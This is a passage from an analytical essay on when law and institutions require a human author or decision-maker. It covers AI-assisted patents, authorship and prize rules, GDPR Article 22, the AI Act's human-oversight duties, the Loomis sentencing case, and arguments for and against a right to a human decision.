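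The patent attorneys Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration. They say the law is the same and the new director is telling examiners to be more flexible. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), writing in March in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, treated the November text as the one in force and called the revision a significant policy shift. Both descriptions fit the chemist, whose odds improved without any new statute or ruling.

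South Africa, which doesn't examine patent applications for substance, granted a patent in 2021 that lists the AI system DABUS as the inventor. An applicant who files abroad first can normally keep the earlier filing date for an American application, but the USPTO refuses this when the foreign application names only an AI system as inventor.

### Journals, a conference and two awards

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to take responsibility for all of it. In 2023 the committee told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and originality. That reason would hold even if the chatbot had done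 all the research, so it doesn't assume that only humans can be creative.

The contribution condition causes a different problem. If a researcher asks a model for a result and the model does all the work, she can't claim a substantial contribution, and the model can't be held accountable for the paper. Under a strict reading of the rules, the paper has no author, much as Thaler's picture has none under American copyright law.

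The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, puts more weight on understanding. Its 2027 call for papers requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the paper. They may use AI freely if they disclose any substantive use. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author has to appear on screen and give the talk, though AI can help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

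The organisers gave their reasons in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Talks are of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions, and the organisers feared a flood of submissions. The previous two conferences drew about 800 papers each. The public list for 2027 has 1,665, or roughly 550 to 830 hours of video at the required length.

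The organisers describe the rules as an experiment and won't announce the accepted papers until February 2027. The video looks like a fairly weak test, because nobody can interrupt a recording with a question, and one author who understands the paper can cover for four who don't. A correct, important proof can also lose its place because its author explained it badly. That is a poor way to select the best papers but a sensible way to plan a meeting where people learn from each other, so whether the rule overvalues human involvement depends on which of these two stated purposes of STOC one has in mind.

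The Grammy rules consider only human contribution. In 2023 the Recording Academy, which runs the awards, decided that only human creators can win and that their contribution must be meaningful and relevant to the category. A song that a person wrote and an AI voice sang could therefore compete for songwriting but not for performance. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which gives the Oscars, was vaguer in April 2025. It said that AI tools neither help nor harm a film's chances, but it also told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. A voter who follows that instruction may well mark a film down for using AI.

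### The Riemann prize

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later two Lean organisations confirmed that it was correct and congratulated Alpöge "on this achievement", according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

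Alpöge has been more careful about credit. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. By his account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that he said on the day that he had yet to master all of it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet.

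The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and it has not said whether Alpöge can have the money. "We haven't decided," its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC, as quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. He added that the rules date from before AI. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute welcomed the proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance" but did not say who, if anyone, would be paid. It defended the principles behind the rules, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

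The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the board approved in 2018, requires a solution to appear in a refereed journal or another outlet that the institute approves. The solution must then survive at least two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, so nobody can collect the prize before December 2028. The rules don't mention AI or require the solver to understand the solution. But other mathematicians must accept it, and presumably they won't until some of them can follow the argument.

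The institute can pay one person or divide the prize among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs". The word "heirs" suggests that the board had humans in mind. The judges in Thaler's case drew a similar inference from the Copyright Act's references to widows and children, but the inference is weaker here because the institute interprets its own rules and can decide otherwise. If it can't settle the attribution, it may pay nobody.

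In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another of the institute's prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Clay's rules allow for such a claim, since an award can include someone who contributed earlier insights. They make no provision for a company as the solver, or for people who later turn a proof that nobody can read into one that mathematicians can use, although the institute seems to value that work most.

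Clay says that it created the prizes to show the public that mathematics has open frontiers, to stress the value of working on the deepest problems, and to recognise historic achievements. Alpöge's case is strong on the third aim and weaker on the second. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng went further in *The Observer*, comparing the proof to a helicopter flight up Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Her comparison is a good argument against awarding a prize for climbing, but a weaker one against awarding a prize for a solution, which is what Clay's rules describe.

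### Contribution, understanding and someone to answer

These rules combine three requirements that human researchers used to meet more or less together. Someone must have helped cause the result, someone must understand it, and someone must be accountable for it if it is wrong.

| Rule | Contribution | Understanding | Someone to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | Conceiving the invention | Knowing what the invention is, but not why it works | Each inventor signs an oath |
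| Medical journals | Substantial work on the research and the paper | No separate test | Every author |
| STOC 2027 | No minimum | At least one author explains the work on video | Every author |
| Grammys | A meaningful human part in the category | None | None |
| Clay prize | Being a "solver" | Enough among mathematicians for general acceptance | None |

Software can't meet the last requirement, because nobody can fine it, sue it or bar it from submitting again. Excluding AI on this ground doesn't require a theory of human uniqueness. But a model can clearly contribute to a proof or to the discovery of a molecule. Where contribution is the only test, as at the Grammys, excluding AI requires another reason, such as supporting working musicians, or simply a preference for humans.

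Alpöge contributed to the Riemann proof and has put his name to it, but he doesn't yet fully understand it. A number theorist who spent the next two years learning to explain every step of the proof would understand it better than Alpöge does today, but she would have had no part in finding it. A laboratory head who signs a paper that her students wrote with a model, without reading it, has neither contributed to the work nor understood it. The journal will still write to her if the paper turns out to be wrong.

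## Laws and rulings on automated decisions about people

Copyright, patents and prizes reward people for what they make, while laws on automated decisions protect people from decisions made by software, such as rejecting a loan application or closing a driver's account. These laws use human involvement as a safeguard, and the person involved is usually an employee of the organisation making the decision.

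France passed an early law on automated decisions about people in 1978. It barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated personality profile, and barred officials and companies from relying on such a profile alone. The European Union adopted the rule for officials and companies in a 1995 directive and then in the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

### What Article 22 forbids

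Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit or being refused a loan counts as significant, but a film recommendation normally doesn't. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so a company can break it even if the person affected never complains.

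The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that someone at the company intervene, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or religion.

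The company must also explain the decision. In an Austrian case, a phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the software had actually applied. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result.

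If an online lender's software refuses an applicant, she can ask for a person to review the decision. That person need not be independent of the lender or more accurate than the software, and nobody has to show that the review improves anything. If the right to human review is meant to improve accuracy, lawmakers have assumed that it does. The right is easier to justify if its purpose is to let her be heard, because she may have information the software lacks, for instance that the unpaid bill on her record belonged to the previous tenant.

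When the European Commission explained the forerunner of the 1995 rule in 1992, it worried that software produces results that look objective, and that officials would give them too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. This problem is automation bias, a term that entered statute only decades later. The drafting history doesn't suggest that anyone wanted to reserve judgement for humans. The exceptions support this reading, because an applicant can agree to let software alone decide about her, which legislators would be unlikely to allow if they thought that only humans can judge people.

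### What a reviewer is worth to a company

A lender can avoid Article 22 by having an employee take part in each decision. It then needs no exception and no longer owes applicants the safeguards that come with one. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month. If employees spend 15 minutes on each, the work takes 2,500 hours, or roughly 16 full-time jobs. At 12 seconds each, it takes 33 hours, less than a quarter of one job. In both cases the lender can tell applicants that a person approved every decision.

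The lender that allows 12 seconds has probably broken the law, because its reviewer has no meaningful part in the decision. But an applicant will struggle to find this out. The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the software's logic only for solely automated decisions, and the lender denies that its decision was solely automated, so she would need the explanation to prove that she was entitled to it. She can still ask for a copy of her data or complain to a regulator, which can demand the lender's records. The rule therefore depends heavily on regulators checking how reviewers spend their time.

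### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a bank refused someone a loan because of information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency to explain the score. SCHUFA revealed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection office in the state of Hesse took no further action, and the applicant went to court.

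The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score, as SCHUFA does, is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation of their score. The bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one if only the bank had made a decision.

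Article 22 can therefore apply even when a bank employee takes the final step. The judges gave more weight to what had determined the outcome than to who formally refused the loan. This makes a nominal reviewer less useful for avoiding Article 22, at least where a company buys its scores from someone else.

The judges did not define "strongly", however. The score looks decisive if a bank refuses 99 of every 100 people with low scores, but its influence is less clear if clerks read payslips and bank statements and then refuse 70. Even 99 refusals are ambiguous, because a clerk who studied every file carefully might agree with an accurate score almost every time. The Court of Justice also left the German court to decide whether German law authorised this kind of scoring, which could bring it under one of the exceptions.

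### Uber's drivers

In a Dutch lawsuit, former Uber drivers challenged the company's decisions to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases its software had flagged, and a district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. It held that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic, since Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had never had a chance to talk to them. The court put the burden of proof on Uber, which is the only party that knows what its reviewers do.

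In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions in which, regulators found, no person took part. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator passed the matter to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

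Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. Blocked drivers earned nothing through Uber. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the blocks fell under Article 22 of the GDPR because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The Dutch regulator, the AP, also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, so the courts have yet to rule.

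Uber disputes the central finding. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site, the company says that most suspensions were short, that a person was always involved in permanent ones and that drivers could challenge them. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. That figure covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the practice affected. But if Uber can show that people really did review the permanent closures, part of the AP's case will fail. The dispute would then depend on what the reviewers knew and did, which is also what the Amsterdam judges asked about Kraków.

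EU legislators have since made a nominal human reviewer less useful to companies that manage platform workers. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) points out in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that the directive also provides for human review of decisions that automated systems only supported. A company therefore can't avoid that review by arguing that an employee gave the final approval.

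### The British and Dutch tests

The United Kingdom kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, and its Parliament rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now automate significant decisions in most cases if they provide safeguards: they must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Human involvement therefore still matters, but less than in the EU, where a genuine reviewer can make an otherwise illegal decision lawful. In Britain, having a genuine reviewer mostly exempts the company from offering the safeguards.

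The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out what it expects of a reviewer in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated in March. The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. They should also consider the data behind the decision, and review the decision while they can still affect the outcome. A review after the company has applied the decision comes too late, although it may still satisfy the affected person's right to human intervention.

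The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants a person to check every decision. If a company checks one case in ten, the other nine are solely automated decisions, however careful the check. Designing the software or entering the data does not count as human involvement in the decision. If it did, every system would qualify. The ICO looks for a person who could change the outcome of the particular case, and it tells companies to record what that person did.

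The guidance also gives an example of human involvement that counts. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager relies on automated records but still makes the decision. By contrast, the decision is solely automated when a bank's software raises a customer's credit limit based on a profile of her spending and an employee looks at it only if the customer objects.

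The distinction is less clear for rules that people write in advance. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the ICO treats the shop's staff as the decision-makers, because the till doesn't evaluate anyone. The same reasoning presumably applies to software that rejects applicants for delivery driving jobs who have no licence. But if a manager writes a points system with 40 factors, including gaps in employment and distance from the depot, the software evaluates each applicant, even though she set every rule. The ICO's examples suggest that this would be an automated decision, though they don't show where a simple rule becomes an evaluation.

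The AP consulted on its draft guidance in March 2025. It agrees with the ICO that a symbolic role isn't enough and that reviewers need authority and competence, but its draft pays more attention to their working conditions. Time pressure or a confusing screen can make a capable employee's review meaningless, so a Dutch company has to look at the workload and the software's design as well as the reviewer. A well-trained employee with full authority but far too many cases could meet the British list on paper, unless the ICO takes its demand for real consideration seriously. The Dutch draft makes that evasion easier to spot because it has companies check the workload.

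### Three hundred rejections in an hour

Dana, a hypothetical recruiter, works for a British supermarket chain. Software scores applicants for warehouse jobs and recommends that she reject 300 of them. She approves all 300 rejections in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, including page loading time. She has taken a course on the software, and her manager would let her reinstate any applicant. The rejection emails go out at the end of the day.

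| What the ICO expects | Does Dana meet it? |
|---|---|
| Authority to alter the decision | Yes, she can reinstate anyone |
| Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Yes, if the course was any good |
| Involvement before the decision takes effect | Yes, the emails go out later |
| Considering the relevant data | No, 12 seconds is too short to read an application |
| Reviewing each decision | No, she has clicked on each one but reviewed none |

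The 300 rejections are therefore solely automated. The 12 seconds recorded in the company's own log are much better evidence of this than the fact that she never disagreed, since the software might have been right every time.

Dana's employer could ask her to read 30 of the files properly, but her involvement would then be meaningful only for those 30 and not for the other 270. It could also separate out people who fail a simple requirement that a manager set in advance. If 120 applicants lack the forklift certificate that the job requires, the manager arguably rejected them when he wrote the requirement. Dana would then have 180 files left, which would take her 15 hours at five minutes each.

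The company could instead admit that the decisions are automated. British law now generally permits this if the software doesn't use sensitive data. An employer would have to check, because applications often mention health. The company would tell the 180 rejected applicants how it had made the decisions and let them respond. If 18 objected and Dana spent 20 minutes on each, she would need six hours. She would do a better job for those 18 than she could for all 180, but applicants who didn't understand the notice or had given up would get no human attention.

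In an EU country, the employer would find it harder to admit that the decision was automated, because it would then need one of the three exceptions. It might struggle to show that automation was necessary when its own recruiter could have read the files. If it had bought the scores from another company, that company might also be making decisions of its own under *SCHUFA*. British judges may consider that ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The ICO's guidance doesn't bind them either, and they may be more lenient than the regulator.

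### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar relaxation in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Companies could call automation necessary for a contract even if an employee could make the same decision. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in hiring and credit, and that human intervention would become a formality.

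National governments in the Council of the EU have resisted part of this. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated 21 May, described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions but kept the looser reading of necessity. Under this draft, a company could automate a decision even if a human could also take it, and if several automated methods worked equally well, it should choose the least intrusive.

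EU governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026. The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that talks will start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Until the talks finish, Article 22 remains as adopted.

EDRi's objection is strong where people have little choice, as in hiring. But the present rule already leads to human intervention in form only, because a company that can't automate openly has a reason to pretend that it hasn't automated. The looser rule would weaken that reason. Whether applicants would be better off depends on how many would use the right to ask for a person, and whether that person would have time to review the decision.

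### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to build and run "high-risk" systems so that people can supervise them, rather than making its rules depend on whether a person took part in a decision. These systems include software for sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators allowed exceptions for police and border work.

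Under the AI Act, deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. In many cases, a person can also demand an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them. This right covers decisions based on a system's output even when they are not solely automated, so an organisation cannot avoid it simply by adding a human reviewer.

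A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the duties if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work, although systems that profile people never qualify. A developer might therefore be tempted to describe a ranking tool as only an aid to the recruiter. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that, under a deal legislators reached in May 2026, developers who claim the exemption must still enter their systems in an EU database, where regulators will at least be able to find them.

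The same deal delayed all these duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The AI part of the package became law after its adoption, which *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) dates to 29 June 2026. So no company has yet had to comply with Article 14, and any claim about how well it works is a prediction.

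Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a human decision. The legislators evidently did not assume that human judgement is reliable, even though the law makes humans the safeguard.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised this provision in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argue that the duty falls mainly on developers, although the bias also depends on where and how people use a system. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give Dana more than an hour for 300 files. They also doubt that authorities can enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself. They propose that the technical standards that will add detail to the AI Act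 should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

Suppose a benefits officer accepts all 100 recommendations she receives from the software, and five turn out to be wrong. A regulator who looks at one of the five can't tell whether she deferred to the software or studied the file and made the same mistake herself. To prove bias, the regulator needs to know what the officer would have decided without the recommendation. Proving that she lacked awareness is even harder, since she may have read the warning, understood it and deferred anyway. In that case the claimant loses her benefit even though the developer has done everything Article 14 requires.

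A duty to test overseers would be easier to enforce than a rule about awareness. An office could slip files with known errors into an overseer's queue and count how many she catches. Researchers measure automation bias in a similar way, and a regulator could set a minimum score. The test would also show whether the overseer adds anything, which the awareness rule would not.

### A risk score in a sentencing file

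American judges have faced a similar problem without a statute like Article 22. In 2013 police in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

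Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS scores in sentencing him violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. The scores described groups of people with similar histories, not him as an individual, and they took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, even if he couldn't see how the software weighed them. It also held that using sex made the predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women, and that the sentence was individual because the judge had considered other factors and had said he would have imposed it without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

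The Wisconsin judges ruled that a sentencing judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. They also required reports containing the scores to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies suggest they misclassify minority offenders more often, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

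The court relied on a person in the loop much as a lender does when it wants to avoid Article 22. It accepted the score because a judge with authority, competence and plenty of information had considered the case. He was far better placed than Dana to review a score. But nobody can verify his statement that the score made no difference, and he may not know himself. A judge who has read "high risk" can't sentence the defendant again as if he hadn't. The European judges in *SCHUFA* avoided the problem by looking at a pattern across many loans, which a court reviewing one sentence can't do.

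The warnings have a similar weakness to the AI Act's awareness duty. A judge is warned to be careful but not told how far to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a serious problem. At the hearing, the lawyers could answer few of the judges' questions about how it worked. The court had denied its developer's request to file a brief.

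The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems used even looser wording. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive allowed for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, subject to extra review by senior officials. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the human judgement may come earlier, when an officer decides to switch the defence system on. The ICO would not count a decision made that far in advance as meaningful involvement in rejecting a job application.

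## Arguments for requiring a human author or decision-maker

Legislators who require a human reviewer and judges who require a human author seldom argue at length for the person's value. Legal scholars and philosophers have argued for it more fully. Some of their arguments claim that a person improves decisions by catching mistakes, which evidence can refute. Arguments about dignity or self-government would hold even if software never made a mistake, and the test for them is whether the person actually supplies what the argument values.

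### Cases nobody foresaw

No one who writes a rule or gathers training data can foresee every case. Some unforeseen cases call for an exception, and only a person can recognise them. So a person must be able to overrule the software.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. The assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because doctors gave them much better care, so a hospital that trusted the rating might have withdrawn that care.

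In both examples the software lacked a fact that a doctor had. The hospital could add a question about transfusions to its form, and a current language model can read a patient's notes and find the refusal. The weak part of this argument, which has been getting weaker, is the claim that only a person can recognise an exception. A person is still useful where nobody thought to record the fact.

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) argues against a general right to a human decision. It considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. Its test case, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because a conscientious official looked into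 it.

Huq finds the case troubling but doesn't think it justifies a right to human review. Reviewers would also hear from people whom the software had rightly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, and would believe some of them. Suppose software refuses 2,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and 500 people appeal, 100 with a good claim and 400 without. A reviewer who gets 90% of the appeals right grants 90 good claims and 40 bad ones, so there are 50 fewer errors. A reviewer who gets 75% right grants 75 good claims and 100 bad ones, so there are 25 more. With these numbers, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is right more than 80% of the time.

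Huq expects many reviewers to fall short, and cites studies in which officials who overrode risk scores made the predictions worse. He also points to American federal sentencing, where the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, in some places almost doubling, after the Supreme Court made the binding guidelines advisory in 2005.

But some errors are worse than others. If wrongly refusing a family housing is twice as bad as wrongly granting it, the reviewer in the example needs to be right only two-thirds of the time. In bail decisions the weighting can go the other way, since a wrongful release may lead to a violent crime. Huq also argues that a claimant's reasons are irrelevant when the law fixes in advance which facts count. That argument doesn't apply to Taylor's case, because the software had the facts wrong and she wasn't asking for an exception.

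In place of human review, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". People could go to court if a tool relied on flawed data, fell below common industry standards, or breached due process, privacy or equality. An audit that finds the fault in the background check fixes it for everyone, whereas the official fixed it for one woman. The strongest objection is that this right gives Taylor nothing if the tool is good overall. Huq accepts this because he thinks what matters is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. She could reasonably want both audits and appeals, and appeals would help auditors find faults. The remaining dispute is about money and how often reviewers are right.

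Even Huq thinks machines are unsuited to deciding questions of causation and questions with a moral component, which include many of those that come up at trial. These are limits of the technology, so this reason for excluding machines would no longer apply if the technology improved.

### Dignity and being heard

Software represents a claimant only as data. An agency that makes an important decision about her on that basis treats her as an object and gives her no chance to say who she is. Nobody should have to accept such treatment, so a person must make the decision.

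Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of this argument. In the strong version, the mere presence of a human makes the decision more humane. In the weaker version, the human matters because of what she does, such as listening to claimants' accounts or letting them contest the result.

Huq's objections apply mainly to the strong version. Dignity is a vague idea, and a 2011 survey found that American Supreme Court justices used the word in five different senses. He also doubts that people always feel more respected by a human. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who is rushed and may dislike her, and impersonal software might spare her that. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

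This shows that some people would be better off without a human, which is a good reason not to force one on them, but not to refuse one to a claimant who asks. Huq suspects that the wish for a person may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. But the weaker version doesn't depend on that preference, since a claimant may want a reviewer because the reviewer can act on what she tells him.

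Eric Loomis made a related complaint about his risk score, which was that software judges people by what others like them have done. Huq replies that humans generalise too, and that software can take in evidence about an individual. But he grants one difference, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen was in fact red, the guesser was unlucky, but the friend's mistake suggests a problem with her eyesight, because her belief, unlike the guess, depended on what the screen was showing.

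A guess based on how similar people behaved is good enough for a prediction, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, but it is a poor basis for punishment. If an agency fines people for fraud because nine in ten claimants with similar records cheated, an honest claimant with such a record gets fined anyway, so she gains nothing by being honest. This is a strong objection to using such guesses for accusations about the past, but meeting it requires evidence about the individual, which doesn't have to come from a human decision-maker.

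### The real reasons

One argument for requiring human judges is that courts owe the losing side an explanation, and a good explanation gives the reasons that actually produced the decision. A human judge can state those reasons, but nobody can reliably extract them from modern machine-learning systems. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Courtney Cox (2026) considers this one of the strongest arguments for human decision-makers, but rejects it.

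Others have objected that judges conceal their biases, but Cox's objection applies even to an honest judge with good reasons. She may face normative uncertainty, which is doubt about what one ought to do even when the facts are clear. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that a statute's wording should govern a case and 40% likely that its purpose should. The wording slightly favours the landlord, but the purpose strongly favours the tenant, who would otherwise lose her home. The judge may sensibly rule for the tenant, because a mistake in the tenant's favour would do less damage. Her written opinion will probably argue that purpose governs, although she thinks it probably doesn't.

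Human judges therefore often fall short of the standard that people set for machines, but they may still do better than machines. A judge who left out her doubts could have written them down, and an appeal court can test what she did write.

Cox then uses normative uncertainty to argue against Huq's position that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Engineers usually have to fix a system's goal in advance, even if nobody is sure what the goal should be. For example, a statute's wording might treat two remedies as equally good while its purpose strongly favours one. A judge unsure whether purpose matters would choose that one, since it fits the wording equally well and may be better overall. A system built to follow only the wording might choose either.

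This objection is strongest against systems with a single fixed goal. Engineers could have a system weigh several theories, but someone must still decide how much each theory counts. Cox's argument therefore supports having people keep revising the goals more than it supports putting a person in charge of every case.

### Someone to answer for it

One argument for requiring a human decision-maker is that somebody must answer for a harmful decision, and software can't. But this doesn't show that a person must make the decision, because the company that built or used the software can pay for the harm, just as factory owners pay for injuries caused by dangerous machinery.

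Putting a person in the loop can shield those with more control from blame. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled regulators about it, which left the pilots' training materials incomplete.

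In 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was in a collision that killed ten sailors. The captain was using a new navigation system in manual mode because it had been unreliable, and didn't know that this removed some of its safeguards. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers.

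The need for accountability is a good reason to name someone who must answer for a system and can change it. The last person to operate the system often can't change it.

### Judges who could stand trial

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that because people in a democracy rule themselves, those who judge should be open to the same kind of judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour today could be the defendant next year, and judges with that in mind. An AI judge can't be a defendant, so it shouldn't judge, however accurate it is. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They admit that this idea, which they call role-reversibility, was not the main historical reason for jury trials, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features.

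A later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated, even in principle. Huq had already argued that a hope for mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. Both claims could be true. A defendant may have no right to mercy and still have a right to a judge who is capable of it, much as a job applicant has no right to the job but may be entitled to an interviewer who could offer it. Whether software can be merciful is harder to settle. Software could reduce a sentence in response to a defendant's letter, so the claim that mercy can't be automated must rest on who grants it and why.

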